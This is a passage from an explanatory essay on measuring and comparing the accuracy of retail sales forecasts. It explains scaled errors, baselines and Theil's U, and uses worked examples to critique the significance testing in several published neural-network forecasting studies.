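The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) also use the $T$ days of training data. They divide the model's error by the error of a simple forecast on those days:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|} \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}$$

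The simple forecast for each day is the sales of the day before when $m=1$, and the sales of the same weekday a week earlier when $m=7$. The idea comes from *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006).

Here are five days of invented sales:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 | 16 | 25 | 10 | 24 |
| Forecast | 18 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
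| Miss | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Miss as a share of sales | 10% | 25% | 20% | 50% | 0% |

The absolute errors add up to 16, so the MAE is 3.2 units. Their squares add up to 70, which gives an MSE of 14 and an RMSE of 3.74. The MAPE is 21% and the sMAPE 19%. If repeating last week's sales gave an MAE of 4 units and an RMSE of 5 in the training data, the MASE is 0.8 and the RMSSE 0.75. The forecast is off by 5 units on both Wednesday and Thursday, but Thursday adds two and a half times as much to the MAPE because the shop sold less that day.

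### Zeros, low forecasts and averages across products

Now suppose the shop sells nothing on Thursday. The MAPE is then undefined, because it requires dividing 15 by 0. Hewamalage and colleagues note that some software skips such days, so forecasts for them no longer count. The sMAPE gives Thursday 200%, its maximum, and would do the same if the forecast had been 1. If the forecast had also been 0, and therefore exactly right, the formula would give 0 divided by 0. The other four measures still work. The MAE rises to 5.2, the RMSE to 7.35, the MASE to 1.3 and the RMSSE to 1.47. The two scaled measures are undefined only if the simple forecast had no errors in training, for example because a new product had not sold yet.

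The measures also differ in the forecasts they reward. Take a product that sells 10 units on half its days and 30 on the other half, with no way of telling which is coming:

| Forecast for every day | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 10.0 | 67% |
| 30 | 10 | 14.1 | 100% |

The RMSE is lowest for a forecast of 20, the true average. The MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 10, because a forecast below actual sales can never miss by more than 100%, while one above them can miss by any percentage. A shop that ordered 10 a day would run out on half its days. The sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. On a day with sales of 20, it is 67% for a forecast of 10 and 40% for a forecast of 30.

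In general, the mean of the possible sales gives the lowest expected RMSE and the median gives the lowest expected MAE. The table shows a tie on MAE because any number from 10 to 30 is a median. Sales usually have a long upper tail, with a few very good days, so the median lies below the mean and minimising the MAE leads to somewhat low forecasts. When demand is intermittent, with no sales on more than half the days, forecasting zero every day gives the lowest MAE. The MASE has the same bias towards low forecasts, but the RMSE and RMSSE do not.

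Hewamalage and colleagues criticise researchers who compare models by MAE after fitting their own model to minimise absolute errors and its rivals to minimise squared errors, which gives their own model an unfair advantage. Jahin and colleagues fitted all eight networks to minimise squared errors, so none had that advantage.

MAE and RMSE are in units of the product, so they are poorly suited to averaging across products. An item that sells 2,000 a day would dominate one that sells 20, and counting in cartons instead of packets would change the result. MAPE and sMAPE have no units, but slow sellers with days at or near zero can dominate the average. MASE and RMSSE suit this job best. M5, a forecasting competition on Walmart's daily sales, used RMSSE and weighted each product by the value of its sales. With both measures, however, a product with very regular sales has a tiny denominator and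 can contribute an enormous scaled error. Another option is to divide the model's MAE on each product by a simple forecast's MAE on the same test days, and take the geometric mean of the ratios. If the error doubles on one product and halves on another, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether an MAE of 4 units is good depends on how much the product's sales vary, and the same is true of the percentages from Singapore and Turkey. To judge the MAE, we need to compare it with the error of a baseline on the same days. A baseline is a simple forecast that a proposed model should beat.

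The *naive forecast* repeats the last known value for every day ahead:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$$

The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the latest known value from the same point in the season. With $m=7$, next Tuesday's forecast is last Tuesday's sales, and so is the forecast for the Tuesday after. *Exponential smoothing* keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

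$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the latest day gets 20% of the weight, the day before 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on.

A plain naive forecast is a weak baseline over 30 days. If the origin falls on a busy Friday, it predicts that Friday's sales for every one of the 30 days. According to lecture notes from Çankaya University, the standard deviation of its error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is 5.5 times as large on day 30 as on day 1. For a weekly seasonal naive forecast, the factor is only 2.2. Both formulas assume that sales drift without returning to a usual level (or, for the seasonal version, to a usual level for each weekday). If sales drift this way from day to day, like many share prices, no method can beat the naive forecast except by chance. But the Bangladeshi product has a yearly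 peak, and probably a weekly pattern too. When Jahin and colleagues scrambled MCDFN's inputs one at a time to test their importance, a weekly calendar signal mattered most.

The weekly seasonal naive forecast captures the weekday pattern but lags behind seasonal changes. For days 29 and 30 it copies sales from 35 days earlier, so it will be too low while demand climbs towards the summer. Repeating the value from 364 days earlier, exactly 52 weeks, keeps both the weekday and the season. But it also repeats last year's overall sales level and misplaces holidays such as Eid, which falls about eleven days earlier each year.

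Both versions also copy the random variation of single days. A shop that sold an unusually high 31 packets last Tuesday will probably sell fewer next Tuesday. Exponential smoothing averages out this variation, but its simple form gives the same forecast for all 30 days. Holt-Winters, a seasonal version, adds an adjustment for each weekday. Adding one for each day of the year is less practical, because three and a half years of training data contain only three or four examples of each date. A forecaster could instead estimate a smooth yearly curve, divide the sales by it and apply Holt-Winters to the result. That forecast and the 364-day one would be reasonable baselines for the Bangladeshi product.

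The choice of baseline matters because a new neural network could comfortably beat a naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's sales, and still be less accurate than a simple four-week average. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) compares several forecasts on the M5 data and rates each from 0 to 100, where 100 means that only unavoidable noise remains. The naive forecast scored 41, although it had to forecast only one day ahead. Averaging the last four sales on the same weekday scored 57, forecasting up to 28 days ahead. LightGBM, a competitive decision-tree method similar to XGBoost, scored 66. The weekday average therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the naive forecast and LightGBM, though this is a rough comparison because the paper uses its own rating scale.

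A scaled error doesn't quite replace this comparison. MASE divides the model's test error by the seasonal naive baseline's error on the training days, usually for a horizon of a single day or season. A MASE of 0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was 20% better than the baseline on the test days, although Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a page of documentation for forecasting software, interprets it as 20% better. Over a 30-day horizon, a good model can have a MASE above 1 simply because sales are harder to forecast that far ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues also show a case where sales shift abruptly at the forecast origin and the model's MASE is above 1, even though the model beats the seasonal naive forecast on the test days. The safest course is to run the baseline on the same origins and horizons as the model and report its error in the same table.

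### The two statistics called Theil's U

Jahin and colleagues print no such row. Their evidence that MCDFN beats a simple forecast is a Theil's U of 0.1181, which they interpret as superiority over the naive forecast because it is below 1. The formula in their paper supports that reading:

$$U = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

The ratio divides the model's RMSE by the RMSE of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales. Dividing MCDFN's RMSE of 4.86 by 0.1181 should therefore give the naive forecast's RMSE, which comes to 41 units for a product that seems to sell roughly 20 a day. Since sales can't fall below zero, day-to-day changes of that size would require many days near zero broken up by huge spikes. It is hard to believe that eight networks could forecast such a series a month ahead with typical errors of 4 or 5 units.

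The formula also implies the same naive error for every network, since they all face the same test days:

| Network | RMSE | Theil's U | RMSE divided by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4.88 | 0.1051 | 46.4 |
| GRU | 4.88 | 0.1082 | 45.1 |
| BiLSTM | 4.94 | 0.1097 | 45.0 |
| CNN | 5.40 | 0.1158 | 46.7 |
| MCDFN | 4.86 | 0.1181 | 41.1 |
| MLP | 5.28 | 0.1184 | 44.6 |
| Stacked LSTM | 5.04 | 0.1331 | 37.9 |
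| Vanilla LSTM | 6.60 | 0.1528 | 43.2 |

The last column should have the same value in every row, but its values range from 38 to 47. The CNN has a lower U than MCDFN but a higher RMSE, which can't happen if both U values have the same denominator.

A likely explanation is that the authors printed one statistic and computed another. The economist Henri Theil proposed two measures at different times under the same symbol, as Signorell, in *TheilU*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, points out. The ratio to the naive forecast is now often called $U_2$. The other, $U_1$, is

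$$U_1 = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum y_t^2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \hat{y}_t^2}}$$

The *@theil* function in the econometrics program EViews returns this measure as the "Theil inequality coefficient". The denominator is roughly the typical level of sales plus the typical level of the forecasts, which is a little over 40 for a product that sells about 20 a day. Dividing 4.86 by 41 gives about 0.118.

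This is an inference from the published figures, and $U_1$ doesn't fit them perfectly either. Its denominator can vary with each network's forecasts, but a range of 38 to 47 is wide for networks that forecast the same product with similar errors. The values may come from different windows. The code would show how they were computed.

If the values are $U_1$, being below 1 does not show that the model beats the naive forecast, because $U_1$ can never exceed 1 for any forecast. If repeating yesterday's sales had an RMSE of 6.3 on this product, its own $U_1$ would be about 0.15, also far below 1. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients*, a guide for university teachers, gives an example in which $U_1$ ranks the worse forecast first. The actual values alternate between −1 and 1. One forecast is zero in all but the last of ten periods and has an MSE of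 0.98. The other is always three times too large and has an MSE of 4. The first forecast is better by $U_2$ (0.50 against 1.00) but worse by $U_1$ (0.96 against 0.50).

Four of the seven models compared with MCDFN have a lower value, whichever statistic the paper used. The paper acknowledges this for the BiLSTM and the GRU, but calls MCDFN's value competitive and notes that MCDFN produces forecasts faster.

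### The error that no model can remove

MCDFN probably does beat the naive forecast. To see why, and how much any model could improve, we need to estimate how much daily sales vary by chance.

Suppose 2,000 people visit a shop each day and each has a 1% chance of buying one packet, independently of the others. The shop will sell 20 packets on an average day, but 14 on some days and 27 on others, even though nothing about the product or the customers has changed. Under these conditions the number sold follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution:

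$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{s}}{s!}$$

Here $\mu$ is both the mean and the variance of the distribution. A forecaster who knew that the mean was 20 would therefore still have an MSE of 20. The MAE would be 3.55 and the MAPE 19.5%.

We can work out the errors of simple forecasts in the same way, if we also assume that the mean for each weekday stays at 20 and that days are independent. The last row gives MCDFN's published errors on the real series:

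| Forecast | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the mean | 20 | 3.55 |
| Average of the last four same weekdays | 25 | 4.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 40 | 5.0 |
| MCDFN | 23.57 | 4.00 |

The seasonal naive forecast has twice the minimum MSE because its error combines the random variation of the day it copies with that of the day it forecasts. The plain naive forecast would have the same MSE of 40, or an RMSE of 6.3, and would do worse on real sales with a weekly pattern. MCDFN's RMSE of 4.86 is well below 6.3. Its advantage over the four-week average is much smaller, and it has no advantage on MAE. On the real series, the yearly rise and fall would also add to the average's error, so this idealised table can't show which of the two would be more accurate. The table suggests that the vanilla LSTM, with an MSE of 43.61, may be no better than copying last week's sales.

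The floor also explains why good models finish close together. If a model's forecast for a day is $\hat{y}$ and the true mean is $\mu$, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{variance of sales} + (\hat{y}-\mu)^2$$

The first term is the same for every model. If it is 20, only 3.57 of MCDFN's MSE of 23.57 comes from error in estimating the mean, against 3.78 for the RNN. Both networks would then be within about 1.9 units of the true mean on a typical day. A model that predicted the mean perfectly would have an MSE only 15% lower than MCDFN's, and one that halved MCDFN's typical error in estimating the mean would have an MSE 11% lower. On the validation data, five networks of quite different design also have similar MSEs, between 22.94 and 23.30, as we would expect if all of them were near a common limit.

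Under the same assumptions, forecasting 19 instead of 20 every day would raise the MSE from 20 to 21 but lower the MAPE from 19.5% to 18.8%. That 0.7-point reduction is as large as MCDFN's lead over the RNN by MAPE. The RNN ranks second by MSE but sixth by MAPE, perhaps partly because its rivals' forecasts are low. Jahin and colleagues report a test statistic for the average difference between forecasts and sales. If they subtracted sales from forecasts, as their wording suggests, every network forecasts too low on average. The statistic is −0.7 for the RNN and between −1.3 and −2.2 for MCDFN, the BiLSTM, the stacked LSTM and the MLP, four of the five networks that rank above it by MAPE.

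All of this depends on the Poisson assumption and on a mean of 20, which is only an estimate from the published errors. The floor on the MSE equals the mean, so a mean of 18 or 22 would move it to 18 or 22. Customers who buy several packets at once raise the variance. If everyone bought in pairs, a product with a mean of 20 would have a variance of 40, and an MSE of 23.57 would be unattainable. Tichy and colleagues report that at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, 87.5% of items sold are bought singly and 9.8% in pairs, so the correction for groceries is moderate. Uncertainty about the number of visitors also raises the variance, while running out of stock lowers it by limiting sales on the best days. The paper's data statement describes the public version of the Bangladeshi series as "anonymized and aggregated", and if that involved rescaling the quantities, the variance would no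 longer equal the mean.

The floor also depends on the information available to the forecaster. The MCDFN series contains no prices or promotions, so the networks in the study cannot distinguish a jump in sales caused by a discount from random variation. Price and promotion data would make some of this apparent noise predictable. Tichy and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Blue Yonder, examined the company's next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's, which use prices, promotions and weather. Over more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day, the errors were only slightly above the Poisson level for both slow and fast sellers. The Poisson figure is therefore a realistic target for ordinary groceries, at least one day ahead.

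As a percentage of sales, the lowest achievable error is much smaller for fast sellers. With perfect knowledge of the mean, the average miss is 74% of average sales for a product that sells one a day, 18% at 20 a day, 8% at 100 a day and 0.8% for a total of 10,000 a day. Tichy and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial forecasts designed to be equally good for all the M5 products. In one hobby department, where a typical product sold about one item every three days, the average miss was 77% of average sales. In a food department with faster sellers, it was 37%. In units, however, the average miss was smaller for hobbies (0.24) than for food (0.90). A manager who compared the departments by either measure would have wrongly concluded that one had worse forecasts.

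## Whether a difference between two models on one series is real

MCDFN's MSE on the test days is 0.2 lower than the plain RNN's. Retraining both networks, testing them on another half-year or using another product would almost certainly change that gap. To judge whether a difference is more than luck, researchers compare it with how much it varies when they repeat the experiment. The conclusion they can draw depends on which part of the experiment they repeat.

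Suppose they measure the gap between two models on $I$ products, in $T$ periods, with $R$ random starts of the training. If luck enters separately from each source, the variance of the average gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{product}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{period}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{R}$$

A researcher who trains two networks five times on one product and tests them in one period has $I=1$, $T=1$ and $R=5$. The spread of her five results estimates only the third term. Her calculation omits the first two terms, which remain at full size, so she can get a very small p-value for a gap that would disappear in a later test period.

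### Random starts

Pagidoju (2026), in *Optimizing LSTM Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Retail Sales Forecasting*, measured how much results vary between training runs while looking for an LSTM small enough for shops without special hardware. The data, from the data science competition site Kaggle, cover 50 items in 10 stores from 2013 to 2017. That makes 500 series of 1,826 days each, or 913,000 daily records. The five networks differ only in their number of hidden units, which sets the size of the running summary that an LSTM carries from day to day. Each takes in 30 days of sales, moving averages and calendar signals. Training used the first 80% of the period, and testing used the rest, which is almost exactly 2017.

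| Hidden units | Parameters | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 71,809 | 23.6% | 4.82 |
| 64 | 19,521 | 12.4% | 2.94 |
| 48 | 11,569 | 12.8% | 2.71 |
| 32 | 5,665 | 12.3% | 2.69 |
| 16 | 1,857 | 12.5% | 2.72 |

The paper calls 64 units the best size, although the 32-unit network has a lower error on both measures. The four smaller networks have nearly the same MAPE, and the largest network's is much higher.

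Pagidoju then ran paired t-tests on five independent training runs. A paired t-test takes the difference between two models in each run and calculates

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $n$ differences and $s$ is their standard deviation. The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise. With five pairs, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a value that large only one time in twenty. For 64 units against 128, $t$ was 8.42. Against 16 units it was 2.16, and against 32 units 1.23, so the test separates the 64-unit network only from the largest one.

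If the MAPEs in the table are averages over the five runs, we can use $t$ to calculate how much the gaps between networks varied from run to run. The 11.2-point gap between 64 and 128 units would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the 0.1-point gap between 64 and 32 units a standard deviation of about 0.2. The 128-unit network therefore seems to have been much less stable than the small ones. Pagidoju attributes its poor result to overfitting, but training settings that didn't suit a network of that size could also explain it.

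The value of 8.42 is good evidence that anyone who repeats this training on these data will again get a lower error with 64 units than with 128. The data contain 500 series, but the test has only five observations, one for each run. All five runs were scored on 2017, so the result isn't evidence about other years. If something peculiar to 2017 hurt the largest network, it would have affected every run.

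The five runs would also share any mistake in the procedure, and there may be one, because the errors look too small. An RMSE of 2.69 is an MSE of 7.2. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean, so a model can only get an MSE that low if the product sells about seven or fewer a day. A product that slow would have a MAPE of over 30%, but the MAPE here is 12%. Sales in the Kaggle data may vary less than Poisson sales do, the errors may be on a different scale from the sales, or the moving averages may have included some of the sales being predicted. A t-test across training runs can't distinguish these possibilities, since each would affect every run in the same way.

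Jahin and colleagues report one error per network, with no range over random starts. Suppose the MSE of each network varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap between single runs of two networks would then have a standard deviation of $0.3\times\sqrt2$, or 0.42, which is twice MCDFN's lead over the RNN. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 would require about 20 runs of each network. At the training times they report, those runs would take less than 15 minutes.

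### One test year, resampled a thousand times

In *Comparative Analysis of Demand Forecasting Models*, Casonatto, da Silva and colleagues (2025) used the same Kaggle data but repeated the test period instead of the training. They averaged all 500 series into a single weekly one and held back the last 52 weeks for testing. XGBoost had the lowest sMAPE, at 1.03%. SARIMAX, a form of SARIMA that can take outside variables (though here it had none), came second with 1.21%. A hybrid of Holt-Winters and XGBoost had 1.36%, Holt-Winters alone 1.39%, and an LSTM 3.7%.

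An error of 1% would be remarkable for a single product in a single shop. It is much less surprising for an average of 500 series, because high sales of one item tend to be offset by low sales of another. If the random variation is independent, averaging $n$ values divides it by $\sqrt n$. Each weekly figure here averages 500 × 7 = 3,500 daily sales, so the variation shrinks by a factor of 59. If each product sold 20 a day with Poisson variation, a forecaster who knew the true mean would miss one product's daily sales by 18% on average, and the weekly average by 0.3%. The remaining error comes mostly from things that affect many products at once, such as the strength of the summer peak. A shop manager ordering one item for one store can't expect an error close to 1%.

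To see how reliable their figures were, Casonatto and colleagues picked a random point in the test year, added everything before it to the training data and forecast a window of random length from there. They did this 1,000 times and calculated a margin of error for each model as

$$\text{margin}=z\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error across windows, $N$ is the number of windows and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margins came out at ±0.04 points for XGBoost and ±0.05 for SARIMAX. These look small enough to settle the order of the two.

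But $N$ is only the number of random draws. Drawing 100,000 windows instead of 1,000 would have narrowed the margin for XGBoost to ±0.004 without adding to the 52 weeks of test data. Those weeks contain only 1,378 different windows (52 that start in the first week, 51 that start in the second, and so on), so 1,000 random draws must include many repeats. Running all 1,378 would give the exact average over that year's windows, but no more information about how XGBoost performs in other years.

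A margin of ±0.04 with $N=1000$ implies that the error varied from window to window with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. If the start and length were drawn evenly from the possible values, the average window was about 14 weeks long, and fewer than four such windows fit into a year without overlapping. With $N=4$, the same formula gives ±0.6. This correction is crude and may overstate the uncertainty in the gap between the models. Both models may have had larger errors in the same weeks, in which case the gap would vary less than either model's error. The paper gives a margin for each model's error but not for the gap.

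The thousand windows also share that year's sales trend. Casonatto and colleagues found that the statistical models tended to forecast too high and the machine learning models too low. They suggest using statistical models where a company produces for stock and fears running out, and machine learning models for perishable or expensive goods. In a year when sales grew faster than usual, the statistical models might have forecast too low as well. Casonatto and colleagues are more careful about their results as a whole, which they describe as specific to the dataset and impossible to generalise.

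### How much overlapping windows are worth

The 124 test windows in the MCDFN study overlap in the same way, so if one network forecasts a single day badly, perhaps because of a festival, that error can look like thirty separate failures.

We can calculate the effect. Suppose the difference in squared error between two networks is independent from one day to the next. Windows that start $k$ days apart then have average differences with a correlation of $\rho_k = 1-k/30$, falling to zero at 30 days. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent windows that would give an equally precise average, is

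$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

For $n=124$ this comes to 4.5. Treating the windows as independent would make the standard error about five times too small and turn a $t$ of 0.5 into 2.6, which most journals would accept as significant.

Even 4.5 may be too generous, because differences on neighbouring days are probably related too. If sales fall faster than usual in October and one network is slow to follow, its forecasts will be too high for weeks. Each of those days adds less information than the calculation assumes.

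### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasters usually deal with this correlation by means of a test named after the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It compares two sets of forecasts for the same series:

1. Choose a loss, such as the squared error, and calculate it for both models at every forecast origin. Subtract the new model's loss from its rival's. The difference $d_t$ is positive where the new model did better.
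2. Average the $n$ differences to get $\bar d$.
3. For each gap of $k$ origins, measure how strongly the differences move together:
$$\hat\gamma_k=\frac1n\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d)$$
4. Use these values to estimate the variance of the average, where $h$ is the horizon counted in steps between origins:
$$\hat V=\frac1n\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)$$
5. Calculate $DM=\bar d/\sqrt{\hat V}$. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

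The sum in step 4 stops at $h-1$ because forecasts further apart have no target days in common, so a good forecaster's errors should be unrelated. Leaving out the sum means treating overlapping forecasts as independent.

With few origins, the test finds significant differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed the usual correction:

$$DM^*=DM\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

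The corrected test also replaces the limit of 1.96 with a larger one, from a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For daily origins and a 30-day horizon, $h$ is 30, and with 124 windows the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.76. But we still have to estimate 29 correlations from 124 values that are nearly copies of their neighbours, so the estimates will be poor, and $\hat V$ can even be negative. Keeping only targets that don't overlap is safer. Then $h$ is 1, and the corrected test is identical to the paired t-test.

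The MCDFN test period has room for five separate 30-day targets. The paper doesn't report errors for each of them, so here are five invented differences in MSE, each the RNN's minus MCDFN's:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in MSE | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.2, about the same as the published gap. The squared deviations from it add up to 2.98, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.98/4}=0.86$ and the standard error is $0.86/\sqrt5=0.39$. Dividing 0.2 by 0.39 gives a $t$ of about 0.5, far below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five periods. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.9 to 1.3, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either MCDFN or the RNN. If later periods kept the same average and spread, it would take about 75 of them to reach significance. That is more than six years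 of testing, longer than the whole five-year series.

The invented spread could be too wide. If the five differences had been 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, with the same average of 0.2, $t$ would be 4.5. A small gap can be real and detectable if it is steady, so the errors for separate periods would be much more useful than another decimal place in the overall average. A sign count, which records only which model had the lower error in each period, can't show whether the difference is real with so few periods. Even if MCDFN had the lower error in all five, with two equally good models one or the other would do so one time in sixteen (about 6%).

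One assumption of the Diebold–Mariano test is that the average difference between the models stays the same over time. This is doubtful for a product with a yearly peak, since one network may be better while demand climbs and another while it falls. Hewamalage and colleagues mention the Giacomini–White test as an alternative that can account for the conditions in which each forecast does better. The Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is a safe assumption for a hundred independent periods but a riskier one for five.

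Hewamalage and colleagues also note that the Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts, not necessarily the methods behind them. In a static split, a lucky random start can improve the forecasts for all five periods, which raises the average difference without widening the spread. The test result would then be correct that this particular MCDFN network is better than this particular RNN, but a second training run might reverse the order. Researchers who want to account for chance in both the training and the test periods can train each network several times for every period, average its errors within the period and then run the test across periods.

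### The t-tests in the MCDFN study

Jahin and colleagues run two sets of t-tests. The first tests whether each network's forecasts differ from actual sales on average. They take a p-value above 5% as a sign of accuracy and robustness, and MCDFN passes.

This test checks only whether a network's forecasts are too high or too low on average. A forecast that is 10 units too high on half the days and 10 too low on the other half has an average difference of zero, so it passes. Forecasting the product's average sales every day also passes, as long as that average doesn't change.

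Larger errors can help a network pass the t-test for bias. Suppose two networks' forecasts are both 1 unit too low on average over 30 days, but the standard deviation of the errors is 2 units for the first network and 5 for the second. The first has a $t$ of −2.7 and fails, while the second has a $t$ of −1.1 and passes, although its RMSE is more than twice as large.

Something like this shows up in the published results:

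| Network | Mean t | Mean p-value | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | −0.17 | 0.459 | 29.20 |
| RNN | −0.65 | 0.527 | 23.78 |
| GRU | −0.67 | 0.524 | 23.78 |
| BiLSTM | −1.46 | 0.207 | 24.41 |
| Stacked LSTM | −1.63 | 0.235 | 25.44 |
| MLP | −2.20 | 0.044 | 27.89 |
| Vanilla LSTM | −4.20 | 0.008 | 43.61 |

The CNN has the $t$ closest to zero but the second-worst MSE of all eight networks, and the MLP fails the test even though its MSE is lower than the CNN's. These figures are averages over several tests, so positive and negative values of $t$ can cancel out. A single $t$ of −0.17 would have a p-value of about 0.87, but the CNN's average p-value is 0.46, which is only possible if its forecasts were too high in some tests and too low in others. A high p-value would be weak evidence of no bias in any case, because it can also mean that there were too few data to find a bias.

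The authors base their claim that MCDFN is significantly better on the second set, which they describe as "10-fold cross-validated" paired t-tests comparing MCDFN with each of the other seven networks by MSE, MAE and MAPE. The p-values fit a test with ten pairs of errors, but neither the paper nor the dataset page by Jahin and Shahriar explains how the authors made the ten folds.

The results themselves give a clue. Against the vanilla LSTM, the value of $t$ is 1024. The gap in MSE between the two networks is about 20. If the gap was similar in the folds, its standard deviation from fold to fold must have been

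$$s=\frac{20\times\sqrt{10}}{1024}\approx0.06$$

A standard deviation of 0.06 is far too small for folds made of different days. Even if each fold held a full tenth of the series, or 183 days, Poisson variation in sales would make the gap vary by about 2 between folds, some thirty times the reported figure. Ten new training runs scored on the same days are hardly more plausible, because the gap of 20 would have had to stay the same to within a fraction of 1% across all ten. I think the ten values were most likely near-copies of each other, for example from scoring the same trained networks on almost the same windows. In that case the test accounted for none of the three sources of variation. With such a small standard deviation, MCDFN's lead of 0.2 over the RNN would have a $t$ of about 10, regardless of how the two networks might compare in another half-year.

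Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation would usually train the models on days after the test block, which contradicts the split by date described in the paper. Any two training sets would also share eight of their nine blocks. The ten errors would therefore be related, and the t-test, which treats them as independent, would again tend to give a standard error that is too small.

### The best of eight

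Even if all eight networks were equally good in the long run, we should expect one to win narrowly by luck. If their test errors differed only by chance, independently and with a normal distribution, the best network would lead the second by 0.57 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.35 in each network's MSE, that lead would be about 0.2.

The winner's test error is also too optimistic, for the same reason the best validation score is. With eight equally accurate models, the lowest test error is about 1.4 standard deviations below the winner's error on new data.

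How far this applies to MCDFN depends on whether Jahin and colleagues settled on its design before they looked at any test results, which outsiders can't know. If they did, they didn't pick it for its luck, and it would have had a one in eight chance of coming first among eight equally good models. MCDFN also had the lowest MSE on the validation set, which is a modest point in its favour. If they instead tried several combinations of branches and kept the one that did best on the test days, there were more than eight candidates. The ablation table alone contains ten further versions of MCDFN, all with higher errors than the proposed one.

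Running many tests also makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. Seven rivals and three error measures give 21 tests, and at the 5% level about one would be significant on average even if no network were better than any other. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the level by the number of tests. For seven comparisons by MSE alone, the level falls from 5% to 0.7%, and with five test periods the required $t$ rises from 2.8 to about 5. They also describe the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods and checks whether any of them differ. A follow-up test is then needed to find which ones. Where the aim is to compare one proposed method with each of the others, they suggest a follow-up test designed for that purpose, which doesn't lose power by also comparing the rivals with each other.

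New data would be a simpler way to deal with the selection. If the retailer has kept its sales for 2018, someone could choose MCDFN and the RNN in advance, ignore the other six networks and compare the two on twelve separate 30-day targets. With the spread in the invented example, the standard error would be 0.25, so even an extra year of data probably wouldn't show whether a gap of 0.2 is real, though it would easily confirm that the vanilla LSTM is worse.

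## Why a result on one product may fail on another

Suppose further testing showed that MCDFN really is more accurate than the plain RNN on the Bangladeshi product, year after year. A retailer elsewhere who sells shampoo would still have to decide whether to use it. To get from "MCDFN beat the RNN on that product" to "MCDFN will beat the RNN on my shampoo", she needs three premises:

1. The difference between the two networks is real and not luck.
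2. Future sales will resemble sales in the test period.
3. Her shampoo is like the Bangladeshi product in whatever decides which network is more accurate.

More testing on the Bangladeshi product can't show whether the shampoo resembles it. The retailer has to know what determines how the models rank and whether the two products have that in common.

A result can carry over between products that differ in some ways, but a difference in sales volume alone can reverse the ranking of two methods. Take two products with the same yearly pattern, rising 30% above their average at mid-year and falling 30% below it at the turn of the year. One sells an average of 20 a day and the other 1 a day, both with Poisson variation. A plain method forecasts the yearly average every day. A flexible method estimates the yearly curve from noisy sales and gets it slightly wrong. Suppose this adds 5% of the random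 variance to its squared error.

| Part of the MSE | 20 a day | 1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation (both methods) | 20 | 1 |
| Ignoring the season (plain method) | 18 | 0.045 |
| Misjudging the curve (flexible method) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total, plain method | 38 | 1.045 |
| Total, flexible method | 21 | 1.05 |

The flexible method has a 45% lower MSE on the fast seller and a slightly higher MSE on the slow seller. The squared error from ignoring the season grows with the square of average sales, while random variation grows only in proportion to them. In this example, the flexible method has the lower MSE when average sales are above about 1.1 a day.

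### Four classes of demand

Forecasters often sort products by how regularly they sell and how much the quantities vary. The first measure is the average demand interval (ADI), which *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) defines as the number of periods divided by the number of periods with demand. The second is the squared coefficient of variation:

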